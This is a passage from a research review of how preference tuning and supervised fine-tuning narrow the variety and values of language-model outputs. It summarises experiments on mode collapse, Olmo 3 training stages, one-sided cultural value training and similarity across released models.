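Suppose four equally good futures have starting shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives new shares of 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The most common future's share grows by a third, while the rarest's shrinks by two thirds. In the terms of the previous section, the effective number of futures falls from 3.6 to 2.9.

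To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, and found that the answer more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. The effect remained when they adjusted for differences in correctness across all 28,283 pairs, with estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

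A second check used five smaller base models and four other collections of preferences, one of them rated by GPT-4 instead of people. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the pairs weren't matched for quality, and a good answer may well be more probable even if raters have no bias toward probable text. The HelpSteer test has the same problem to a lesser degree, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. A garbled answer is both improbable and unhelpful, so some of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

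The value 0.57 also can't be used directly in the power 1 + α/β, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.05, using 0.57 directly would give a power of 12.4. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent α on the whole-answer scale is only about 0.003, which gives a power of about 1.06. The effect can still be large, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If raters favour the more typical of two answers by odds of 1.42 to 1, tuning at β = 0.05 multiplies that answer's odds by 1.42 to the 20th power, or about 1,100.

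These tests concern typical text, and none of them was about the future. A typical text doesn't have to show a typical society. For example, a description of a monarchy in plain, familiar prose could be more probable than a description of a democracy in an eccentric style.

### What the equations leave open

Real training stops well short of the perfect solution. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small assistant on ordinary chat requests using a reward model, its average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, variety of wording rose, and the number of distinct ideas in ten answers hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96). The loss of variety was modest, nowhere near as extreme as odds of e^100. Xiao and colleagues expect early stopping to reduce the bias but not remove it, since training still moves the model toward the same target.

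Stopping early doesn't always help, because the route to the target can narrow a model too. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. According to the formula, the odds between 1 and 2 should have stayed where they began. Instead, all but one of the runs with a standard KL penalty ended up giving a single number. It was usually 1, the likelier choice at the start, but not always. (Their remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards to make good answers equally likely, and many of those runs kept both numbers.)

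*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains how this can happen. When a model is trained on reward alone, the push an answer receives is its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two good answers each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while the answers that make up the other 50% earn nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. The first receives a push of 0.15 and the second 0.10, so the gap between their probabilities widens. The push weakens as bad answers disappear, and a KL penalty works against it, so how far the model concentrates on one answer depends on the details of training. In one of the paper's experiments, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one of four equally rewarded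 regions on a grid.

The formula may not describe the target of every method in use. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same request, combines preferences and starting probabilities differently.

Published values of β are also hard to compare, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale when a program marks answers 0 or 1, but only a fortieth of the range for a reward model whose scores typically run from 11 to 15. The 55-to-45 example assumes that rewards are on the scale that reproduces raters' choices, but the scores of a reward model that has overfitted its data may not be. Xiao and colleagues accept that β can then correct the scale, in which case a β below 1 does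 less harm than the table suggests.

Tuning can also make a model more varied. In the toy example with two good regions, tuning with β = 0.132 turned starting odds of nearly seven to one into an even split. Tuned models also aren't always less varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two answers from the same assistant match, relative to two answers from different people. On survey questions, this ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four assistants tested. On programming problems, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means the assistant's answers were more varied than those of human programmers.

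The equations assign probabilities to texts, and a future's share is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that depict it, which can number in the thousands. Suppose that one future has five stock versions with a probability of 10% each, and another has fifty versions with 1% each. Both start at 50%, but at power 2 the first rises to 91% because writers describe it in fewer ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also shows that under strong optimisation a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh everything else in their group, so a future that raters like less on average could still become the more likely one because of a handful of brilliant stories. The mathematics does not favour private flats over common ownership. If 55 raters in 100 had preferred answer B, the tuned model at β = 0.05 would describe the street that owns its machines 98 times out of 100.

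## Experiments that compare a model before and after tuning

Real training stops short of the target that the equations describe, so only experiments can show how much variety a model loses. The most direct experiments compare versions of one model from successive stages of training. Those in this section test whether tuning reduces variety in general, using summaries, stories, contested questions, word associations and computer programs. None of them had a model describe the future.

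### The early dispute over mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always wrote that the question had no single answer, often with more than 99% of the probability on one next token. When janus rewrote part of a reply, the text usually followed the change for a while and then returned to much the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its answers fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense.

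The post originally blamed RLHF, even in its title. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". So RLHF wasn't necessary for mode collapse, and the post's main examples gave no reason to single it out. Janus still thought that RLHF could cause it too, and cited a summariser that OpenAI had optimised too hard against a reward model. The summariser used one misspelt template for almost any plea for advice. When most of a product's training is unpublished, its replies can't show which stage of training caused them.

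Kirk and colleagues could separate the effects of two of the stages because they trained the summarising models themselves. They applied SFT to LLaMA 7B using about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons. RLHF reduced variety much more among the 16 summaries of one post than across posts. The loss affected wording and meaning, but not how often summaries contradicted one another. The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, with no further training. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as those from SFT alone, so the reward model's scoring can't by itself explain the loss of variety across posts.

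Two of Kirk and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. In early tests on general instructions, the SFT and RLHF models showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, failed on long answers. Raising the KL penalty should also have preserved more of the SFT model's variety, but both quality and variety fell. They do not explain this drop, but it suggests that the perfect solution poorly predicts how changing β affects a real training run.

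### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Kirk and colleagues measured variety only from SFT onwards, so they couldn't tell how much SFT itself had removed. Karouzos and colleagues could measure that loss in Olmo 3, because its makers also published the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and they drew 16 answers to each prompt.

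The versions form three lines that start from the same base model. Think (the reasoning version) and Instruct (the general assistant) both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and their reinforcement learning rewarded mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

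| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Averages over 15 tasks include a good deal of mathematics and code, where sameness may be harmless. Two of the tasks are more relevant to depicted futures. WritingPrompts asks for stories, and PRISM contains prompts on contested topics. Their scores on the SBERT measure were:

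| Task and line | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Think | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Stories, Instruct | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics, Think | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Contested topics, Instruct | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both finished assistants had lost 78% of the base model's variety on contested topics and 63% on stories. In both lines, most of this loss came at SFT, and DPO accounted for no more than about 15% of it. The Instruct line's average of 23 points for DPO comes largely from other tasks, such as news summaries and a set of questions about common misconceptions, where DPO removed roughly half of the base model's variety.

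The loss of variety in stories came with a large gain in quality. An AI judge preferred both assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although 16 stories amounted to 2.6 effective kinds instead of 6.9. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero wasn't rewarded for storytelling, so there was little reason for its training to change the stories. The 93% in the table therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves variety. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of theirs. Rewards for checkable answers also aren't human preferences, so these results provide little evidence about RLHF.

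It's harder to tell whether the answers on contested topics also converged in the positions they took. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, though some of those contradictions may be incoherence. The Instruct model's answers no longer contradicted one another more often than they agreed.

They also tested whether the Think model's answers are alike because it writes out its reasoning first. When they made it skip the reasoning, variety hardly changed on contested topics (0.09 to 0.10) and rose a little in stories (0.20 to 0.25). They conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that changing the format can't restore it. The results for summaries of Reddit posts fit this conclusion less well. Without reasoning, their variety doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35,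 but the summaries also got much worse, so part of that variety may be worthless.

### Data or method

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages, which suggests that the training data matter as well as the method. Think's SFT examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from more sources, including several versions of GPT, and left out the reasoning.

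The two lines are less separate than they appear in the table, because the makers of Olmo 3 started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after that model's own SFT. The first round of SFT had reduced variety to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%. SFT thus lowered variety with one set of examples and restored some of it with another. This is perhaps the best evidence in the study that the choice of training data affects variety, although retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

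Both lines nevertheless finished at about the same level, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affect when and how sharply a model narrows, but may not affect how narrow it ends up. They attribute the small effect of DPO in the Think line to how little variety SFT had left. DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, so when a model's answers are nearly all alike, it has little to learn from. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO even raised variety slightly.

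The same three researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, had more control over the data in a smaller experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries. Variety of meaning was 0.46 after SFT on the original summaries of Reddit posts, and 0.24 with DPO on Reddit preferences. They then replaced the training material with news summaries written by a larger teacher model, and treated the teacher's summary as the preferred one in every comparison. Variety dropped to 0.07 or 0.08 with every method that learns from a fixed set of examples. With PPO and GRPO, which train the model on its own fresh answers, it was 0.22 and 0.25 respectively.

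So the choice of data made a bigger difference than the step from SFT to DPO did. Part of the drop may be due to the change from Reddit to news, since SFT on a mixture of the original Reddit and news summaries also gave a lower score (0.31). But the teacher's phrasing also appears in the new model's output. Its summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football all began "The article discusses" and continued with the same series of stock phrases. That pattern appeared in about 10% of the new model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, compared with 0.2% of those written by people. The AI judge still gave the models that learned from the teacher some of the highest scores in the study.

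### How the first words narrow the rest

A language model writes one token at a time, and every token limits what can sensibly follow. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has for its next token:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's whole answer, and N is the answer's length in tokens. A branching factor of 5 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens.

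Across several tasks, tuned versions of Llama had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for the first three tokens, the base model would have 12³ = 1,728 effective openings and the tuned model would have fewer than two.

Tuning doesn't cause all of the narrowing within a text, because base models also become more predictable as they write, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To confirm this, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Tuning mainly lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

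The researchers suspect that tuning works largely by changing how a model begins its answer. In a test, the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3 wrote the answers, but a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model was unsure of it. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell as well. Evidently, a few words in an assistant's style can lead a base model into a narrow set of continuations that it could already produce. This doesn't prove that tuning does nothing more.

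An opening can narrow a description of the future in a similar way. An answer that begins "Everyday life in 2075 will probably be shaped by" has committed to a forecast and can hardly become a bleak novel. But the branching factor counts all choices equally, whether or not they change the future described. A model could have a hundred ways to describe the morning light and only one way to complete "The city is governed by", or the reverse.

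Yang and colleagues also compared training stages on a story-writing task, using the older OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another family of models, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. A repeated form of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest answers, reduced it less. SFT therefore doesn't always account for the larger share of the reduction, although it did in Olmo 3.

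### Variety between simulated people

Researchers sometimes use a language model in place of survey respondents, which makes sense only if the simulated people differ from one another as real people do. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether they do, using five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had been through preference tuning (or, in one case, an extra round of it).

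In the first task, 150 simulated people were each asked twice to name a colour for a word such as "chalk" or "fame". If one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, the population is equivalent to one person answering at random. The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate how likely it was that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician.

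The preference-tuned models usually scored lower on both tasks, though the Gemma pair was a partial exception. No model matched people on colours, and only a few models, all without preference tuning, matched them on concepts. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, but the models generally didn't. Murthy and colleagues suggest this is because developers may tune models more heavily on political subjects. The researchers also gave each simulated person a race, gender, home town, age and job, but this added less variety than putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question.

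The comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning very well. Only two of the five pairs are the same model before and after a round of preference tuning, and Murthy and colleagues had to drop one of these from the colour task because a model gave too many invalid answers. The other three pairs share a base model but differ in the rest of their fine-tuning, so their supervised fine-tuning data could explain the gap. The design would still suit a study of depicted futures. Researchers could ask each simulated person for two descriptions of society in 2075 and check whether descriptions from different people differ more than the two from the same person.

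### Evidence that tuning can add variety

Preference tuning made the valid programs that Shypula and colleagues tested less varied in wording but more varied in meaning. It had the opposite effect on Olmo 3's open-ended text.

Much of the disagreement about variety in meaning probably comes from whether a study filters outputs for quality. On one programming test, the Olmo 3 base model solved 1.6% of problems on the first attempt, while the finished Think model solved 87.7%. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on that test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained.

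They did not filter the stories this way. Since the judge nearly always preferred the tuned models' stories, a strict filter might discard most of the base model's and reverse the result. But filtering doesn't always favour the tuned model. On a set of writing instructions with checkable requirements, more than four fifths of the loss of variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The base model met the requirements less than half the time, but its correct answers still comprised 3.2 effective kinds, against 2.1 to 2.3 for the finished assistants. This writing task is much closer to describing a future than programming is.

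The difference in wording may come from the measure. The n-gram score pools all 16 answers, so repetition within an answer lowers it, as does repetition between answers. For stories, the score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model. Base models are prone to repetition, so some of that rise may only mean that each story repeats itself less. If a tuned model writes programs in one consistent style, its score would fall.

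A September 2026 study by Skobelev and colleagues raises a different objection, because two of its four assistants, both Qwen models, wrote more varied programs than people did. The researchers fine-tuned all four on human answers to surveys and programming problems. After training on roughly 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical variety was within 10% of the human level. On programs, the models also moved towards the human level, some from above and others from below.

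They also proved that the probability that two of a model's answers match can differ from the human probability by at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model). If that divergence is 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.1. A model that has learned the human distribution well must therefore have about the right variety. Training on too few examples can reduce variety, though. On one survey, the only model that began near the human level fell to less than half its original variety before it recovered.

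All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study doesn't compare a model before and after preference tuning. It does show that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model. SFT brings the model closer to its examples, which reduces variety when two teachers wrote them and can increase it when thousands of people did.

### What stage comparisons can attribute to preference tuning

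The best evidence that preference tuning itself reduces variety comes from summarization experiments in which two teams trained the same model with and without it. For stories and contested topics, most of the drop in Olmo 3's variety happens during SFT, and a smaller drop follows during preference tuning.

In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, SFT and DPO each removed about the same share of the variety present when the stage began. SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed 37% of what was left. As a share of the base model's variety, DPO's drop was only 23 points, because 62 points remained when it began. DPO might have removed more if it had come first, but nobody ran the Olmo 3 stages in a different order.

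Preference tuning can also affect a model through its SFT data. Some of Instruct's examples came from GPT-4, which had been through RLHF. If preference tuning had narrowed GPT-4's answers, Olmo 3 would have learned the narrower range during SFT, and a comparison of stages would attribute the loss to SFT. The DPO figures therefore measure the effect of one round of preference tuning on one model, not how far preference tuning across the industry has narrowed the text that new models learn from.

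These experiments also don't show what disappeared. When the effective number of kinds of story fell from 6.9 to 2.6, the stories may have lost whole forms of government, or only settings, plots and bad endings. The Olmo 3 versions are public, so someone could give each one the request about everyday life in 2075 and classify the societies in the answers.

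## Experiments that train a model toward one side of a value conflict

The Olmo 3 measurements couldn't show whether the finished assistants had come to favour one side on contested topics. Dierking and colleagues tested this kind of narrowing directly by training models to favour one side of a value disagreement, then checking whether a user could still get the other side by asking for it.

### Three ways to ask one question

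The questions came from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,953 that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, on opposite sides of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions, from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's comparisons of countries, are acceptance of hierarchy, individualism or collectivism, tolerance of uncertainty, competition or care, long-term or short-term thinking, and indulgence or restraint.

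For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of twelve runs. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so the experiment measures the effect of extra training rather than the whole change from a base model.

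One of the questions on individualism asks how schools should evaluate pupils. The individualist answer is to judge each pupil on personal performance, and the collectivist answer is to judge the whole class on what it achieves together. The model receives such a question in three forms:

- **Neutral:** The prompt labels the two answers A and B and asks for one letter. It names no perspective, so the reply shows the model's default.
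- **Steered:** The prompt first states a principle, such as putting loyalty to the group first, and orders the model to follow it without exception. A second version does the same for individual autonomy.
- **Recognition:** The prompt states one of the principles and asks only which answer fits it better.

The researchers presented the two answers in both orders and averaged the results. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both principles, and as recognised only if it matched both principles to the right answers. In a separate test, they removed the two answers and had the model reply in a few sentences, and another language model rated each reply on a seven-point scale between the two sides.

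### The default narrows before the alternative disappears

After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on nearly every test question. It did so 99% of the time even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out, so it had learned something more general than the answers to specific questions. Its default in free-text replies also shifted, although the training contained only multiple-choice questions. The table shows how Llama-3.1 changed during SFT, averaged over the twelve runs.

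| Measure | Before | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable multiple-choice questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Default in free text (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free text when told to take the other side (7 = fully follows) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

By the end of training, the model almost always chose the trained side's answer to multiple-choice questions, whichever principle the prompt stated. Its free-text replies were much easier to steer. Even after 1,314 updates, they leaned toward the other side on average when the prompt called for it. So part of the loss of steerability on multiple-choice questions is probably a habit tied to that format.

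DPO shows that a model can have a one-sided default and still be easy to steer. The default of GPT-4.1 mini collapsed almost completely at every setting, but with a KL penalty weight of 2 more than 80% of questions remained steerable. With a weight of 0.05, fewer than 25% did. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of this weight, so their β of 20 is a weight of 0.05.)

With RLHF, the default also depended on the penalty. To imitate disagreement among raters, the researchers reversed the preference labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The next table shows how often Llama-3.1 then chose the trained side by default.

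| KL penalty weight | No labels reversed | 25% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strongest penalty) | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 0.001 (weakest penalty) | 92% | 93% | 70% |

Reversing a quarter of the labels made almost no difference under the weakest penalty, because the reward model, trained on one label per question, had learned the majority's value as the general pattern. In every dimension, it favored that value on at least 90% of unseen questions about familiar topics. The minority's answer had therefore largely disappeared before RLHF began, whereas in the earlier calculations the reward model recorded the raters' split exactly and the minority's answer disappeared during RLHF.

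With 45% of the labels reversed, the reward models barely distinguished the two sides. Their median reward gap was at most 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.50 when all the labels agreed. However, each reward model trained for only six or seven steps, and longer training might have led it to favor more strongly the side that 55% of the labels preferred.

In multiple choice, RLHF reduced steerability faster when the penalty was weaker. The free-text replies don't fit this pattern, because models trained with the stronger penalty ended up harder to steer. The replies' average score for following a stated principle ended at 4.31 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and at 5.38 with 0.001. In free text, the loss of steerability depended mainly on how long training lasted.

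### Whether the model can't or won't give the other view

Steering might fail because the model no longer recognises which answer fits the other view, or because it recognises that answer but doesn't give it. The recognition prompts distinguish these cases. During SFT, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1 recognised both sides fell from 76% to 11%. Steering rarely worked when recognition failed. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the right answer but didn't follow the instruction.

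Dierking and colleagues then trained the twelve one-sided Llama models only to match answers to principles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, both higher than before the one-sided training. By default, the models still chose the side they were first trained toward on 90% of questions, although this fell to 35% in one run that had favoured short-term thinking. Free-text replies also became easy to steer again, but about one in eight was unusable, and in one run most were unusable.

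This repair suggests that a company could keep a chosen default without giving up the alternatives. The same paper proposes another method, stance-distribution matching, for changing the default itself. The repair doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded so similarly that practice on one may have helped with the other.

A smaller experiment also weakens the case that recognition explains the drop in steerability. It used 719 political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. One-sided SFT reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition alone still raised steerability to 66%, while the default stayed on the trained side 90% of the time.

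Some of the measurements are shaky. The researchers ran each setting only once, and in most of the RLHF setups the letters A and B together received less than 40% of the model's probability, so the test often compared two unlikely replies. The main SFT result doesn't depend on these low-probability comparisons, because in six of the runs the letters kept at least 80% of the probability and steerability still ended at 0.9% or less.

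A more basic limit is that each run deliberately pushed a single value in one direction, whereas companies train for many aims at once. The experiments therefore show what such training can do, but not how much of it any released model has had.

### Ordinary preference data push less hard

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, chose training data closer to what developers use. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with SFT and preference tuning, and asked successive versions of each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

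SFT largely set the models' positions, often very early, and the examples determined what those positions were. Two datasets, neither meant to teach values, had different effects on the smallest Llama model's answers about immigration. Training on real conversations with GPT-3.5, whose answers were mostly neutral, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training on machine-written instructions with mostly supportive answers raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

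Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the positions much less. The preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in tone, length or style, so the comparisons contained little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but that seems to understate it for some topics. On climate change, PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, raised the share of supportive answers by 20 percentage points.

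They also built pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the share of supportive answers by 53 points, because SFT had already made such answers fairly likely. When they rewarded opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, although a weaker KL penalty let it move further.

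That seems to conflict with the RLHF results of Dierking and colleagues, whose models did change their defaults. The difference may be because Dierking and colleagues calculated the reward for both answers to every question, whereas PPO learns from answers the model writes and so has little to reinforce if the model rarely opposes immigration.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that many leading models' answers vary much less than people's preferences, and that the usual ways of collecting preference comparisons therefore miss major differences in values. If both answers assume the same values, a rater with different values can't express them by choosing between the two.

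### What released models favour

Released models are harder to steer than their base models, but the loss is far smaller than in the one-sided experiments. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three released models with their base models on tasks that require adapting to new information, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons, rose in 7 and didn't change significantly in 33. For individual respondents to the World Values Survey, it fell from about 42% to 40%. The study compared only the base and released versions, so any stage of post-training could have caused the drop.

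Earlier research examined models' default opinions. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2023, using questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, that models over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after tuning on 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. The base model Llama 2 agreed with Nigerian opinion 2.5 percentage points more than with American opinion, while the tuned chat version agreed with American opinion 3.5 points more than with Nigerian opinion. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and the lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1, while the gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The shifts are real but modest, and Ryan and colleagues couldn't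 tell which stage of tuning caused them because Meta hadn't released the version after supervised fine-tuning.

More recent work finds a similar tilt. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested eight models and found them closer to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than to opinion in Myanmar or Egypt. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports, using two international surveys, that models simulate some countries' values less well than others'.

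Users can reduce this tilt with two prompting methods, but neither removes it entirely. In the eight-model study, prompting in a country's language brought the answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of 240 cases. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT models in which cultural prompting improved the match for over 70% of countries.

A model can also move closer to one country's average opinion without its answers becoming less varied. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews work in which models' answers to World Values Survey questions varied little and their bias changed from topic to topic. It also cautions that the answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that correcting for this makes them more evenly spread. Some apparently firm opinions may therefore be reactions to the layout of the question.

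*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that forced choices can also hide how a model would normally reply. When Wang and colleagues removed the two options from 60 of their questions, GPT-4 presented both sides without choosing in five sixths of its replies, although its multiple-choice answers showed clear leanings on several dimensions. But a neutral reply doesn't guarantee wide coverage. In work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, cited in *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models that covered more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less politically neutral.

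### From answers about values to future societies

None of these studies had a model describe a future society, but doing so would involve many choices like those in CDEval. A story about 2075 might show whether workers argue with their managers, whether pupils earn grades alone or together, and whether an old man's children or his whole neighbourhood look after him. A model that favoured the individual in every such conflict would keep depicting one kind of society.

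Asking for a different society might not help if training has weakened the model's ability to portray the values behind it. A model trained hard toward individualism might describe the street that owns its machines in common but have its residents behave like private owners. The free-text results suggest that such a model is more likely to portray the other side's values weakly than to be unable to portray them at all, since even the heavily trained models leaned toward the other side when told to. But those replies were only a few sentences long, and a story has to sustain unfamiliar values for pages.

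It is also uncertain whether values learned in tuning would carry over to stories about the future. In the one-sided experiments, they carried over to work and family. Ryan and colleagues found no such effect in Starling, a model tuned using a reward model that ranked countries much as Americans do. Starling did not pick up that ranking, and how it ranked countries stayed close to its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the tuning prompts don't cover. If few of those prompts concern future societies, the values in the futures a model depicts may come mostly from its original training text.

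The eight-model study compared the models with human opinion at different times and found that they matched contemporary opinion best. A model might therefore give the people of 2075 the values of the 2020s. To test this, researchers could ask the same model to depict societies with today's values and societies whose values have changed, then compare who governs, works and provides care in each.

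## Surveys of released models and the similarity of their ideas

Someone who finds one assistant's picture of 2075 too narrow can ask another company's assistant. Several research teams have tested whether different companies' models give different ideas when asked for metaphors, slogans, creative uses for a hammer or one-word answers. None compared the societies in the futures that models depict. Surveys of released models also cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of other training.

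### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. From the 26,070 open-ended requests in their dataset, Infinity-Chat, they chose 100 for testing and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical.

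A single model often gave similar answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among its 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

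Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. They measured the similarity between answers that shared a request but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the team identified different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two models whose answers average 0.71 are therefore no more similar than answers with different ideas usually are. The shared request does not explain all of the similarity, though, because answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

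Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them, which averaged about 8. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the average would be 1 if every model's answers were completely different from the others', and about 22 if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. The observed average is closer to 1, so the models are less interchangeable than the word "hivemind" suggests.

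Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's metaphors about time, from 43 of its models. About 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving, although the metaphors had seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers, in the original study's plot. Well over a hundred other images also appeared, many of them in one model's long lists, but a user who switches models will most likely get another river. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows whether their answers to this request would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers.

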